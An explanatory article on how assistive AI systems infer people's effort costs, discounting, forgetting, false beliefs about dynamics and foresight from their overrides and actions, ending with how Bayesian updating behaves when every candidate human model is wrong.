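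In the three-route example there are just three classes. A passenger overrides both A and B if c is below 1.5, only A if c is at least 1.5 but below 3, and neither if c is 3 or more. The candidates 1, 2 and 4 each represent one class. If the true value is 2.7, which is not on the car's list, the car will still predict every response correctly by settling on 2.

A finite set of policies can still be too large to work with. With 25 squares and eight moves, there are 8²⁵, or about 4 × 10²², policies that a human might consider best. Only a small number of these arise in the experiments because each experiment varies only two planning parameters, and a small change in either usually leaves the human's behaviour unchanged.

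Knowing the human's behavioural class is also not quite enough for an AI whose objective includes the human's return. Passengers with c = 1.6 and c = 2.9 respond in the same way, but the second one's effort cost per override is 1.3 higher, which affects whether route A is worth testing. This doesn't matter for the AI that Çelikok and colleagues simulate, because its reward includes its own known penalty for overrides but not the human's effort cost.

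The AI represents its belief by a set of particles, each a candidate θ with a weight that gives its probability. Before the interaction starts, the AI solves every particle's decision problem and stores the predicted responses, so that it only has to look them up later. The machine-optimistic rule is deterministic, so the AI keeps the particles that predicted what the human did and discards the rest. Zhu and colleagues later used nested sets of particles because their AI had to track a user's changing memory as well as fixed parameters.

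If too few particles remain, the AI can create new ones by slightly altering the survivors, but it would then have to solve new decision problems while the human waits. To save time, Çelikok and colleagues propose training a neural network beforehand on many solved examples, so that it can predict a new candidate's response without solving its problem. Neither of their experiments needed this. Altering the survivors also can't produce a candidate outside the family of models that the AI started with; for example, changing a candidate's probabilities of failure won't turn it into a hyperbolic discounter.

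The AI still has too many possible sequences of proposals and responses to examine them all, so it plans by simulation, using a method adapted from Katt and colleagues. Before each real proposal it plays out many imaginary futures. Each one starts by drawing a particle at random according to the weights, and the simulated human behaves as that particle predicts until the end. The AI builds a tree of proposals and responses, and records the average return that followed each proposal. At each point in the tree it next tries the proposal with the highest value of

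average return so far + w × √(log(N + 1) / n)

where N is how often the simulations have reached this point, n is how often they tried the proposal there, and w is a constant. The second term favours proposals that the AI has rarely tried.

This search accounts for the value of information without a separate step. Only simulated humans who would override a proposal reach the branch that follows an override, so the averages in that branch reflect what the AI would know after the override. Katt and colleagues prove that drawing one model per simulation converges to the correct Bayes-adaptive solution as the number of simulations grows. With a limited number of simulations, the plan is approximate, which affected one of the experiments.

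### A detour that the passenger will accept

Çelikok and colleagues ran two simulated experiments, each with 19 random seeds. The experiments took about 12 hours in total on one laptop core. The first, Food Truck, is the journey past the doughnut shop, which they adapted from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015).

Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people whose preferences change as a temptation gets closer. A "sophisticated" person predicts the change and may take a longer route to avoid a tempting shop. A "naive" person expects their preferences to stay the same, walks past the shop and gives in. The passenger in Food Truck is naive in this sense. The AI makes up for the passenger's lack of foresight by taking a detour like the one a sophisticated person would choose unaided.

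The simulated passenger discounts hyperbolically, with k = 7.5. The AI knows neither k nor c. It starts with 2,000 particles, one for each combination of 400 values of k and five values of c. Half of the k values are low enough that the passenger would drive straight to the vegan restaurant, as the AI would, and the other half are high enough that the passenger would stop for a doughnut.

Computing the passenger's action-values for 400 different rates would be slow, but a hyperbolic discount curve is a weighted average of exponential ones:

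1/(1 + kt) = ∫ (1/k) λ^(1/k − 1) λᵗ dλ, with λ running from 0 to 1

The AI can therefore solve the ordinary problem for a range of exponential discount factors λ and average the results, using weights that depend on k. This only approximates the value of the best plan, because a patient and an impatient discounter may have different best plans, and the average mixes the values of both. If the plan were fixed, the only error would come from using a limited number of factors.

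When k is high, the outcome depends on the effort cost.

| Effort cost c | What the passenger allows | Where the AI learns to drive |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Neither the direct route nor the detour | To the doughnut shop |
| 0.21 to 0.4 | The detour only | To the vegan restaurant by the detour |
| Above 0.4 | Both | Straight to the vegan restaurant |

The middle row is the three-route example in another form. The direct route is best, but the passenger overrides it at the shop, and the detour is the best route they will accept. With c = 0.21, the AI tried the direct route in the first few journeys and the passenger took over. This ruled out a low k or a high c, so the AI updated its belief and took the detour on later journeys. The passenger gained a great deal in the end, but only after the AI had driven them to the doughnut shop at least once to learn what they would do.

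These effort costs are tiny compared with the undiscounted rewards, such as the vegan restaurant's −10 on arrival and +20 one step later. But the passenger bears the effort cost immediately and in full, whereas a reward of 20 that is ten steps away is worth only 20/76, or 0.26, to the passenger now. The passenger therefore has little reason to override a turn whose consequences are far off. This helps explain why the passenger accepts a detour several steps before the shop but not being driven past the door.

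When c is 0.01, the AI can't help in this way. The passenger overrides both the direct route and the detour, and the AI learns to drive to the doughnut shop itself. This saves the passenger the slight effort of taking the wheel, but doesn't improve the meal. A passenger with a high c doesn't override the direct route, even though they want to stop. Çelikok and colleagues compare a very high effort cost to over-reliance on automation, and a very low one to a refusal to use it. In this experiment, over-reliance gives the best result because the AI is right about what the passenger will be glad of later.

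If k is low, the passenger agrees with the AI and never overrides it, so the AI neither learns anything about c on the direct route nor needs to.

### Learning from a fearful human

The second experiment, Food Shelter, uses the food and shelter game of Dimitrakakis and colleagues. Finding food gives a reward of 1. The shelter collapses with probability 0.1, and each step that it stays collapsed carries a penalty of 0.1. Every move has a 10% chance of failing and ending on a random neighbouring square.

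The human overestimates this chance by an error ε for straight moves and by 2ε for diagonal ones. Çelikok and colleagues set ε to 0.45, the value at which the human did worst in the earlier study. The human then believes that straight moves fail 55% of the time and that diagonal moves always fail. The effort cost c is 0.05. The AI knows the true probabilities but not ε or c, and starts with 1,200 particles, one for each combination of 12 values of ε and 100 values of c.

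The researchers compared four conditions over 100 steps:

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Centaur | The AI infers ε and c from the human's responses |
| Ideal | The AI knows ε and c from the start |
| Naive | The AI plans as if the human were not there |
| Human | The human acts alone on the mistaken model |

Here "naive" describes the AI, whereas Evans and colleagues use it to describe a person. The meaning also differs slightly from the NAIVE condition of Dimitrakakis and colleagues, in which the AI expected the human to act on a correct model.

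The centaur identified the human's model in about the first 10 steps, and its return stayed above those of the naive AI and the human. It did so by finding situations in which the human would allow a diagonal move. With an effort cost of 0.05, the human would allow the move if they thought it only slightly worse than their own favourite.

Ten steps is very quick for 1,200 candidates, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024. An override carries more information than a plain "no" because it also shows what the human would rather do. But the speed also suggests that many of the candidates behaved alike, and that the AI only had to find the right group of them.

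The speed of learning also depends on the true values being among those the AI considers. The AI considered errors from 0 to 0.45 and effort costs from 0 to 0.5, and the true values were 0.45 and 0.05. In Food Truck, the passenger discounted hyperbolically, as the AI assumed, at a rate within the range it considered. In both experiments, the simulated human always followed the machine-optimistic rule, and the human and the AI could see the whole state. If part of it were hidden, they could also disagree about what situation they were in. Çelikok and colleagues write that all models of humans are wrong, and claim only that an AI with a good space of models can infer a useful one. Their experiments give the AI a space that contains the true model, so they don't test what happens when the space is misspecified.

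With such exact filtering, a single mistaken override by a real person could eliminate every particle that correctly described them. New particles would then be generated from survivors that described the person incorrectly.

The graphs plot the AI's return, which includes its larger penalty of 0.2 per override in Food Shelter, so they make the naive AI look worse for the human than it was. In Food Truck, plotting the AI's return makes no difference once the AI has settled on the detour, because the passenger no longer overrides it.

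In another check, Çelikok and colleagues set ε to 0, so that the human and the AI both had the correct model and had nothing to disagree about. The centaur, ideal and human conditions did about equally well, but the naive AI did worse because it didn't run enough simulations to find the best policy. The human overrode some of its mistakes. Part of the naive AI's poor result in the main experiment may therefore also come from inexact planning, rather than from ignoring the human's beliefs.

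### When the human is right

Çelikok and colleagues also swapped the two task models in Food Shelter, so that the human had the correct probabilities and the AI assumed diagonal moves always failed. The naive AI did very badly because the human overrode it many times. The ideal AI and the centaur did about as well as the human acting alone.

The researchers describe this as the human teaching the AI a better policy through overrides. The AI adopted better behaviour without correcting its own beliefs about the task. It learned what the human would allow and proposed that to avoid the penalty of 0.2. Without the penalty, it would have had no reason to prefer proposing the human's favourite action over proposing another and being overridden, since the same action takes effect either way. The result therefore depends on the penalty the designer sets as well as on what the AI infers.

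The override rule also protects a human who is right about the task. If they allow a proposal, they lose at most c compared with their best action, and if they override it, they lose exactly c. With c = 0.05, such a human loses at most 0.05 per step even with the worst possible AI, or 5 over the 100 steps of the game. The AI's penalties over the same period could reach 20. A human who is wrong about the task has no such protection, because the loss they weigh against c may be very different from the real loss.

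## Inferring memory, foresight, false beliefs and noise

The AI of Çelikok and colleagues learned its human's beliefs about the task from overrides, and in their experiments the human and the AI could both see everything relevant. People also make mistakes for other reasons. A shopper who walks past the milk and then turns back may have forgotten it, expected it on another shelf, not thought far enough ahead or slipped. A reminder would help in the first case and a map in the second. An AI can infer the cause of a mistake only if its human models include that cause, and most inference methods include only one or two causes.

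### A memory that fades

In Zhu and colleagues' model, the user keeps a record of everything they have seen and done, but the record deteriorates. The user works out what is probably true from the damaged record, then chooses by the Boltzmann rule, which adds random noise. The user reasons soundly, so apart from that noise, all their mistakes come from memory.

An agent that can't see the whole state normally updates its latest belief with each new observation and doesn't need to store the old ones. This doesn't work for a user whose memories change later, because if they lose something they saw ten steps ago, every conclusion they drew from it has to change too. The simulated user therefore recomputes their belief at every step from their whole damaged record of past observations.

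Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-maze, a classic test of working memory. The user starts in a hallway and sees only the nine squares around them. A room at the bottom contains an object, and the user has to go to the arm at the top with the same object. The correct arm gives a reward of up to 1, which falls with the time taken, and the wrong arm gives nothing. At every step, the user forgets each sighting of the object with a fixed probability, called the forgetting rate.

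The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 11 forgetting rates from 0 to 1. With perfect memory, the user takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the correct arm. At a rate of 0.4, the user stays longer to look at the object. Looking longer helps because each sighting is forgotten separately. A single sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps, but with three sightings there is a 52% chance that at least one does. At a rate of 0.7, the user sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At a rate of 1, looking is pointless, so the user picks an arm at random.

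These users have learned to plan around their own forgetfulness. Someone who forgot just as quickly but trusted their memory would leave after one look, and none of the 11 policies would describe that person's behavior.

### Tracking the rate and the memory together

The AI sees what the user sees and does, but it doesn't know the user's forgetting rate or which memories have survived. It has to infer both at once, because the rate affects which memories survive, and the memories affect what the user does. An exact calculation would have to consider every set of memories that could have survived, and the number of these sets grows very quickly with time.

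Zhu and colleagues instead use a nested particle filter. Each outer particle is a candidate forgetting rate. It has its own set of inner particles, each of which is a guess at what the user now remembers. After every action by the user, the AI does the following:

1. It moves each inner particle forward one step, by adding the newest observation and deleting memories at random at the candidate rate.
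2. It works out what a user with those memories would believe.
3. It looks up how likely such a user would be to take the action that the AI observed.
4. It multiplies the inner particle's weight by this probability.
5. It multiplies the candidate rate's weight by the average of these probabilities over its inner particles.
6. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the only candidate forgetting rates are 0 and 0.5, and they start out equally likely. The user has seen the object and has since had two chances to forget it. A user who remembers the object goes back to look with probability 2%, and one who has forgotten it does so with probability 90%.

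Under the candidate rate of 0, the probability that the user goes back is only 2%. Under the rate of 0.5, the user has a 75% chance of having forgotten, so the probability is 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 90%, or 68%. If the user goes back, the AI's belief in the rate of 0.5 rises to 97%, and the inner particles show that, if this rate is right, the user had almost certainly forgotten the object. If the user carries on instead, that belief falls to 25%.

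The AI needs a trained policy for every candidate rate, and training one while the user waits would take too long. The outer particles therefore keep their initial rates, and only their weights change.

In the simulations, the AI's average estimate of the forgetting rate was off by 0.0087 after 100 steps. Guessing 0.5 for everyone would be off by 0.27 on average. The error had fallen 90% from its level after the first step by step 45, and 95% by step 78. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, which is two or three trips through the maze. Noisier choices slowed the inference, and the final error was larger at the noisiest setting.

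The candidate rates were 0.1 apart, so an error of 0.0087 was possible only because the true rate was always one of them. For a user with a rate of 0.45, the nearest candidate would be off by 0.05. That error would be small, but the AI also knew how the maze worked, how noisy the user's choices were and what form the forgetting took. The users were simulated with the same model the AI used to interpret them. Real people can misremember an object as well as forget it, and a lost memory can come back. Zhu and colleagues say their memory model is probably too simple for real people.

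### Matching the help to the memory

The researchers then trained an assistant that uses the filter's estimates. It knows where the goal is, and at each step it can do nothing, remind the user of something they saw or suggest a move.

| Forgetting rate | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Rarely intervene |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Give many more reminders and suggested moves |
| 0.9 to 1 | Rely more on suggested moves, because the user would soon forget a reminder |

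The assistant also learned when to help. In a sample run, it gave moderately forgetful users occasional reminders just before they had to choose an arm. For a user with no memory, it only suggested the last move.

These results depend on a second human model, of how people respond to help. The simulated user always believes a reminder, but follows a suggested move only when unsure what to do. A user who is confident but wrong will therefore ignore a suggestion but accept a reminder. If real people also doubted reminders, the assistant's choices might no longer be the best. Zhu and colleagues report the type and timing of the help, but not how much more often it brought users to the correct arm, so its effect on the human's return is unknown.

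### False beliefs about how things work

People with perfect memories can still misjudge what their actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred a person's internal dynamics, which are the results the person expects from each action. Çelikok and colleagues inferred a similar error, but represented it as a single number in a small grid world. Reddy and colleagues' method also works when positions and speeds vary continuously, and they tested it on people.

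An AI can learn the real dynamics by recording what happens after each action. It can't learn the person's internal dynamics in this way, because the results that the person expected may never have happened. Reddy and colleagues instead look for dynamics under which the person's actions would have been sensible. They start with tasks whose rewards the AI knows, and link the expected results to the actions by two equations:

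Q(s, a) = average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) over the next states s′ that the person expects

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), with the sum running over all available actions a

The Boltzmann rule then turns the action-values into probabilities. The algorithm adjusts the internal dynamics and the action-values together to make the observed actions as likely as possible, and penalises action-values that don't satisfy the equations. It produces a single best estimate, so, unlike the particle filter, it doesn't show how uncertain the AI should be.

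With only one task, the algorithm could explain almost any behaviour by assuming that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. More tasks rule this out. If a person presses "left" whenever the target is below them and "up" whenever it is to their left, they have probably mixed up the keys, and seeing both targets makes this clear. In simulations on a 7 × 7 grid, the estimates became more accurate with more targets. It can also help to assume that the person expects only results that some action could really produce.

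Once the AI has the internal dynamics, it can help without knowing the person's current goal. When the person presses a key, the AI works out where they expect it to take them and takes the action whose real result is closest to that expectation, as measured by KL divergence.

Twelve people tried this in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 games with help and 45 without. On their own, they played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. The internal dynamics that best explained their play were those of a slower game. With help, they succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also rated whether the game carried out their intended actions on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 2.75 without help and 5.25 with it.

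The experiment is good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence of why. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%. People with slow reactions might play as if the game were slower than it is, and a slower spacecraft would help them even if they understood the physics perfectly. The experiment only compared playing with help to playing without it, so it can't separate these explanations. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the true dynamics but plan with simpler ones to save mental effort.

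The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the method can tell people apart. The researchers helped each participant using internal dynamics inferred from earlier participants' games. When they later fitted the participant's own games, they got the same result, so the participants seem to have shared one misjudgement. The method also requires that the AI know the real dynamics and that the person's beliefs stay fixed. In tasks with continuous positions and speeds, the internal dynamics had at most seven adjustable numbers.

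### How far ahead people look

People can also plan badly because they consider only the next few steps. How far ahead they look may vary from moment to moment, for example under time pressure. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer this planning depth in each state, along with the person's rewards. Their data come from two simulated tasks, in which 52 people crossed a road and 47 people overtook cars on a highway.

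The researchers trained one policy for each of several depths. A policy of depth h adds up the rewards over the next h steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. Heavy discounting, by contrast, would also reduce the weight of the second and third steps. The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for crossing the road, and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for driving.

All the policies share one reward function, which comes from a classifier that learns to distinguish people's moves from the policies' moves. After training, the researchers fit a "router" that gives the probability of each depth in each state. They choose the probabilities that make people's actual moves most likely.

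The table shows how often each model's likeliest move matched the person's, in episodes that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Model | Crossing the road | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no rewards or planning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

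Letting the depth vary with the state added three to four percentage points. But direct imitation predicted people's moves better in both tasks, and in the driving task, a simple rule based on the time to a collision did as well as direct imitation. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a model of foresight, and the improvement doesn't establish that people change how far ahead they look. The reason to infer the depth is that it might explain a mistake, which direct imitation isn't designed to do.

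Kim and colleagues looked for independent support in questionnaires. Among drivers, inferred depth increased more when a car was close ahead if they scored higher on impulsivity, with a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for their scores in the game. However, estimates of this change in depth were only weakly consistent across repeated training runs (0.17 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement). For pedestrians, inferred depth fell near a vehicle, and the link with impulsivity wasn't statistically significant. The researchers call inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure.

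### Noise and effort in what people say

Two people can make the same choices, but one may find them harder. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, try to measure both the choices and the difficulty. They studied 400 older adults who took a screening test for cognitive impairment. In the test, participants described aloud how they would walk through a supermarket and collect the ingredients for a dish. A language model converted the descriptions into moves on a map.

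The researchers fit five numbers to each person. One is the β of the Boltzmann rule, which expresses how reliably the person chooses good moves. The other four describe effort, and measure how long the person spoke, how many characters they used, how many turns the conversation took and how long they paused. Each is relative to what is normal for the number of moves described, so a long description of a long route doesn't count as extra effort. The probability of everything the person did is the product of two parts:

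P(moves and speech) = P(moves, given β) × P(speech, given the moves and the effort numbers)

The AI can estimate β and the effort numbers separately because β appears only in the first part and the effort numbers only in the second. In simulated data, each estimate changed a lot when the true value of its own parameter changed, and hardly at all when the others changed.

The true values for real people are unknown, so Kang and colleagues tested whether the five numbers could identify people with cognitive impairment. In cross-validation, a randomly chosen person with impairment received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person without it 70% of the time, compared with 62% using the screening test's own score and 50% by guessing. In a separate group of 68 people, the result was 67% using the five numbers, 70% using a language model's 768-number summary of the transcripts, and 76%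 using both.

"Effort" here is different from c, the effort of an override. A talkative person may be much more willing than a quiet one to take over from an AI, despite using more words. To infer c, an AI still has to see which proposals a person will tolerate.

The β in this model also has to account for every kind of poor choice. One participant with a major cognitive disorder walked past the meat section without buying the meat the task required. The model correctly assigns this a low probability for someone following the task, but can only treat it as noise. The participant may have forgotten the meat, failed to notice the section or misunderstood the task. An assistant would need to know which, because a reminder helps someone who forgot but not someone who misunderstood the task. The data also come from a single task with a known goal.

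### Estimating a person's reasoning while sharing control

When a person and a robot move an object together, both act at once, so the robot can't make a proposal and wait for an answer. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) study systems like this, in which the two inputs combine. They infer how many rounds of reasoning about the robot the person goes through.

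They define these rounds with a level-k model. A level-0 human acts as if the robot weren't there. The first robot policy is a best response to that human, the next human policy is a best response to that robot, and so on. The researchers compute a small bank of such policies before the interaction starts. The level k is a different measure of rationality from β, since a level-0 human may carry out their policy perfectly.

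During the interaction, the robot predicts how the system would move under each candidate human policy and compares the predictions with the actual motion. Candidates with smaller errors receive higher probabilities. A forgetting factor reduces the influence of older errors. With a factor of 0.9 per step, for example, an error from ten steps ago counts for about a third as much as a new one. This lets the estimate adapt when a person changes their behaviour, and makes a single slip less damaging than in the exact filtering of Çelikok and colleagues.

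The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the candidates. With the quadratic costs in the paper, it needs only the average human input. If the person has a 70% chance of pushing with a force of 1 and a 30% chance of pushing with a force of 3, the robot can plan for a force of 1.6. This shortcut wouldn't always be safe, because if a person might steer left or right around an obstacle, the average of the two would be to steer straight into it.

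The researchers tested the method only in simulation, on a standard stabilisation problem and a robot arm that moves in a plane. The estimated mixture of human behaviours moved closer to the simulated one over time, and the robot's accumulated cost was lower than when it planned for the likeliest candidate alone or averaged its stored responses. But the probabilities over the bank always add up to 1, so a person who resembles none of the candidates will still look like some mixture of them. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify behaviour outside the bank.

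### When the AI and the human trust observations differently

Even an AI that has inferred a person's beliefs correctly may be unable to act on its own better information, because the person can override it. In the T-maze, a single reminder fixed this by restoring the user's memory. It is harder to fix if the human and the AI have seen the same things and drawn different conclusions. Çelikok and colleagues call this the belief alignment problem.

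The example is RockSample, in which a rover earns a reward for collecting good rocks and a penalty for collecting bad ones. The rocks' locations are known, but not which rocks are good. The rover can measure a rock from any distance, but the measurement is less reliable from further away. The sensor works well at long range, and the AI's model reflects this, so the AI plans to measure every rock from the starting corner and then visit only the good ones. The human thinks the sensor is very poor, so they override the AI in order to drive to every rock and measure it there.

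In earlier examples, the AI found a compromise that the human would accept, such as the detour around the doughnut shop. Here it could drive part of the way before measuring, but the human would still distrust the result and might override the AI's next action. The AI could repeat the measurement until the human was convinced, but this might take longer than visiting all the rocks.

Suppose a reading taken from a distance is right 95% of the time, but the human thinks it is right only 55% of the time. Both the human and the AI start out 50% sure that a certain rock is bad, and skipping it would save six steps. After one reading of "bad", the AI is 95% sure and the human is 55% sure. If the human will agree to skip the rock only when 90% sure, the AI needs 11 readings of "bad" in a row to persuade them. At one step each, these readings take more steps than skipping the rock would save, so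 the AI does better to let the human visit it.

The readings also make the two beliefs differ more at first, then less. The KL divergence between them rises from 0 at the start to 0.41 after one reading and 0.49 after two, because the AI learns faster than the human. It then falls to 0.10 after 11 readings.

Çelikok and colleagues prove a bound on how this gap can change in a single step. If the gap is now D, its expected size after the next action and observation is at most

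(1 − α)D + 3v√ε − (vD / (√2 log(1/μ)))²

α measures how much the environment reshuffles itself, and v measures how much the observations reveal, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. ε is the size of the human's error about the sensor, and μ is a lower limit on the probability that either party assigns to any state. The bound assumes that the AI is right about the sensor and that both parties know how actions change the world.

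The first term accounts for old disagreements mattering less when the world changes. Two people who disagree about whether a shop had a queue this morning may still agree about the queue now. Rocks don't change, so α is zero in RockSample and the first term doesn't reduce the gap. The second term allows the gap to grow, because a person who misjudges the sensor can draw the wrong conclusion from each reading. The third term reduces the gap, and is largest when the beliefs are far apart and the observations are informative. In RockSample the AI can influence the gap only by taking more measurements, which takes time. More measurements raise both the second and third terms, so the bound doesn't guarantee that they will reduce the gap.

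The bound seldom guarantees anything in a world like this. The gap cannot exceed log(1/μ), so when α is zero the third term can outweigh the second only if ε is less than v²/36. If the sensor is right 95% of the time, this condition requires the human to estimate its accuracy at about 89% or higher. The human who estimates 55% is far below this, although 11 readings would still persuade them. An upper limit on the gap also can't prove that persuasion will fail. The case for the trade-off therefore rests on the RockSample example, which Çelikok and colleagues reasoned through without running a simulation.

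They suggest that the AI could explain its reasoning by showing the human its predictions, and that a human who can learn might come to judge the sensor more accurately. In the example, a human who accepted that the sensor was right 95% of the time would agree to skip the rock after one reading.

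## What Bayesian updating does when every candidate model is wrong

In simulations by Çelikok et al. and Zhu et al., the AI's candidate models included the simulated person's true planning parameters. With real people, every candidate may be wrong. More data will then usually lead the AI to assign almost all its probability to one of them, even if that model has the wrong goals or effort cost for the person.

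### Why the AI becomes sure of a wrong model

Suppose a passenger accepts a certain detour on 70% of trips. An AI considers two human models, one that gives a 60% chance of acceptance on each trip and one that gives 90%, and initially thinks they are equally likely to be correct. After 50 trips with 35 acceptances, it is 99.9% sure that the 60% model is correct, even though the true rate is 70%.

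Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short derivation that explains this. Let P(y) be the true probability of a response y, and let P₁(y) and P₂(y) be the probabilities under the two models. By Bayes' rule, each response multiplies the odds of model 1 against model 2 by P₁(y)/P₂(y). The logarithm of this ratio splits into two parts:

ln(P₁(y)/P₂(y)) = ln(P(y)/P₂(y)) − ln(P(y)/P₁(y))

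Over many responses, the average of ln(P(y)/P₁(y)) approaches K₁, the KL divergence between the truth and model 1, and the average of ln(P(y)/P₂(y)) approaches K₂. After t responses, therefore,

odds of model 1 against model 2 ≈ prior odds × e^(t(K₂ − K₁))

In the example, K₁ is 0.022 and K₂ is 0.154, so 50 trips give odds of about 740 to 1.

The odds depend only on the difference between the two divergences, so any error the models share cancels out. If the models had predicted acceptance 20% and 10% of the time, both would have been much less accurate, but the same 50 trips would have given odds of nearly 6 billion to 1 in favour of 20%. The AI's certainty depends on its assumption that one of the candidates is true, which Bayesian updating does not test.

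Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior (the probabilities after seeing the data) concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. There may be several of these, and the posterior need not settle on any one of them. Suppose the passenger accepts half the time and the models predict 40% and 60%. The two fit equally well, so the odds between them drift at random. After 400 trips the odds are typically around 3,000 to 1 in favour of one model, but the favoured model may change as the trips continue.

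*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives conditions for the posterior to concentrate when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The prior must give some probability to candidates close to the best-fitting one, and the data must be able to distinguish the truth from worse-fitting candidates. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that the condition on the prior isn't enough by itself. The derivation above is enough for a short list of candidates that all allow every possible action.

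Adding candidates doesn't solve the problem unless one of them is true or close to the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart's earlier paper, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), proves a similar result for models too flexible to describe with a fixed number of parameters.

The AI's stated uncertainty can also be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a model with the right average but the wrong spread. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 3, its 95% intervals for the average contain the true average only about 49% of the time. More data makes the intervals narrower but no more reliable. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves a related result, without requiring smoothness, for models whose log-likelihood is concave in the parameters. Boltzmann models of single choices meet this condition if β is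 fixed and the action-values are linear in the unknown parameters.

Because Bayesian updating can be this overconfident, another updating rule may do better. Bervoets, Faure and Renou suggest that non-Bayesian updating may help in Berk's setting, even when the learner isn't interacting with anyone else.

### The best predictor can have the wrong goals

KL divergence measures how well a model predicts what people do. Their goals are latent variables, which affect the data but never appear in it. Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that the values that predict best are a good guide to latent variables only if the model is well specified.

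One of his examples is a straight line fitted to a curve. The best slope depends on which part of the curve the data come from, and collecting more data from the same part won't help. Another is a model of drink purchases that leaves out the weather. People want cold drinks on warm days, so the model may attribute the preference to something else that varies with temperature, or underestimate how strong buyers' preferences are. The value of a variable named "utility" in such a model need not match what anyone wants.

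In a related essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans apply the argument to inferring people's goals. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts their behavior on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the right goal can easily predict worse if it is slightly wrong about something else.

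Suppose the enjoyment model gives a 99% chance of boring work on every day, including day 100. The other model has the right goal but underestimates the person's diligence. It gives a 90% chance of work on each of the first 99 days and a 99% chance that the person collects the reward on day 100. If the person works for 99 days and then collects the reward, Bayes' rule favours the enjoyment model by more than 100 to 1. The other model's small errors on the first 99 days outweigh the enjoyment model's one large error on day 100, the only day that reveals the goal. An AI that believed the enjoyment model would expect the person to keep doing the boring task even if a shortcut to the goal appeared.

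Steinhardt and Evans also simulated an AI that watches Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last day, and tries to infer how much she values finishing it. One version assumes that she plans optimally apart from random noise. After six days, it is very confident that the paper isn't worth the work to her. When she finally writes it, this version attributes all her behavior to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. Another version allows for hyperbolic discounting and never becomes confident that she doesn't care. An assistant using the first version might have stopped reminding her about the paper several days before the deadline.

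Steinhardt suggests judging a latent value by how well it predicts behaviour in many different situations, including ones that haven't happened. This test would show that the enjoyment model is wrong as soon as someone offered a shortcut. He acknowledges that it is unclear how to train a system this way, because there is usually no data on situations that never happened.

One reader of his essay objected that a capable AI wouldn't keep fitting a straight line to an obvious curve, and would try other models until one fitted. Another doubted that anyone could write down a well-specified model of a person without modelling every neuron. Trying other models works if the data reveal the poor fit, but an AI that chooses its own actions can stop collecting the data that would reveal it.

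### How the AI's own actions select the evidence

The three-route example shows how this can happen. Routes A, B and C are truly worth 10, 8 and 4, but the passenger wrongly prefers C. The passenger will switch from A to C if the effort of switching, c, is below 3, and from B to C if c is below 1.5.

The true c is now 2, but the car considers only 1 and 4, to which it assigns equal probability. It assumes that a passenger with either value randomly departs from the predicted response to A or B 10% of the time, so no single response can rule out either value. The real passenger always overrides A and always accepts B, and nobody overrides C.

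In each round the car offers the route with the highest expected return for that round. If c is 1, for example, it expects A to return 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10, or 3.7. If c is 4, it expects A to return 9.

| Round | Belief that c = 1 | Expected from A | Expected from B | Expected from C | What happens | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6.35 | 5.35 | 4 | Car offers A, passenger overrides | 2 |
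| 2 | 90% | 4.23 | 3.87 | 4 | Car offers A, passenger overrides | 2 |
| 3 onwards | 98.8% | 3.76 | 3.55 | 4 | Car offers C, passenger accepts | 4 |

Both candidate models predict that the passenger will accept C, so the car's belief stays at 98.8% when the passenger accepts, and it keeps offering C permanently. Over ten rounds the passenger's return is 36. It would have been 80 if the car had always offered B, and 40 if the passenger had driven alone.

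From round 3 onwards the car predicts the passenger's behaviour perfectly, so a check of its predictions would find nothing wrong. The two earlier overrides of A were not surprising either, because a passenger with c = 1 would be likely to make them.

Planning further ahead wouldn't give the car a reason to offer B either, though it might lead the car to test A for longer. Under both candidates, A has a higher expected value than B, and the car expects to learn exactly as much from the passenger's response to A as from the response to B. B is the best choice only for a passenger who would override A and accept B, and neither candidate describes such a passenger.

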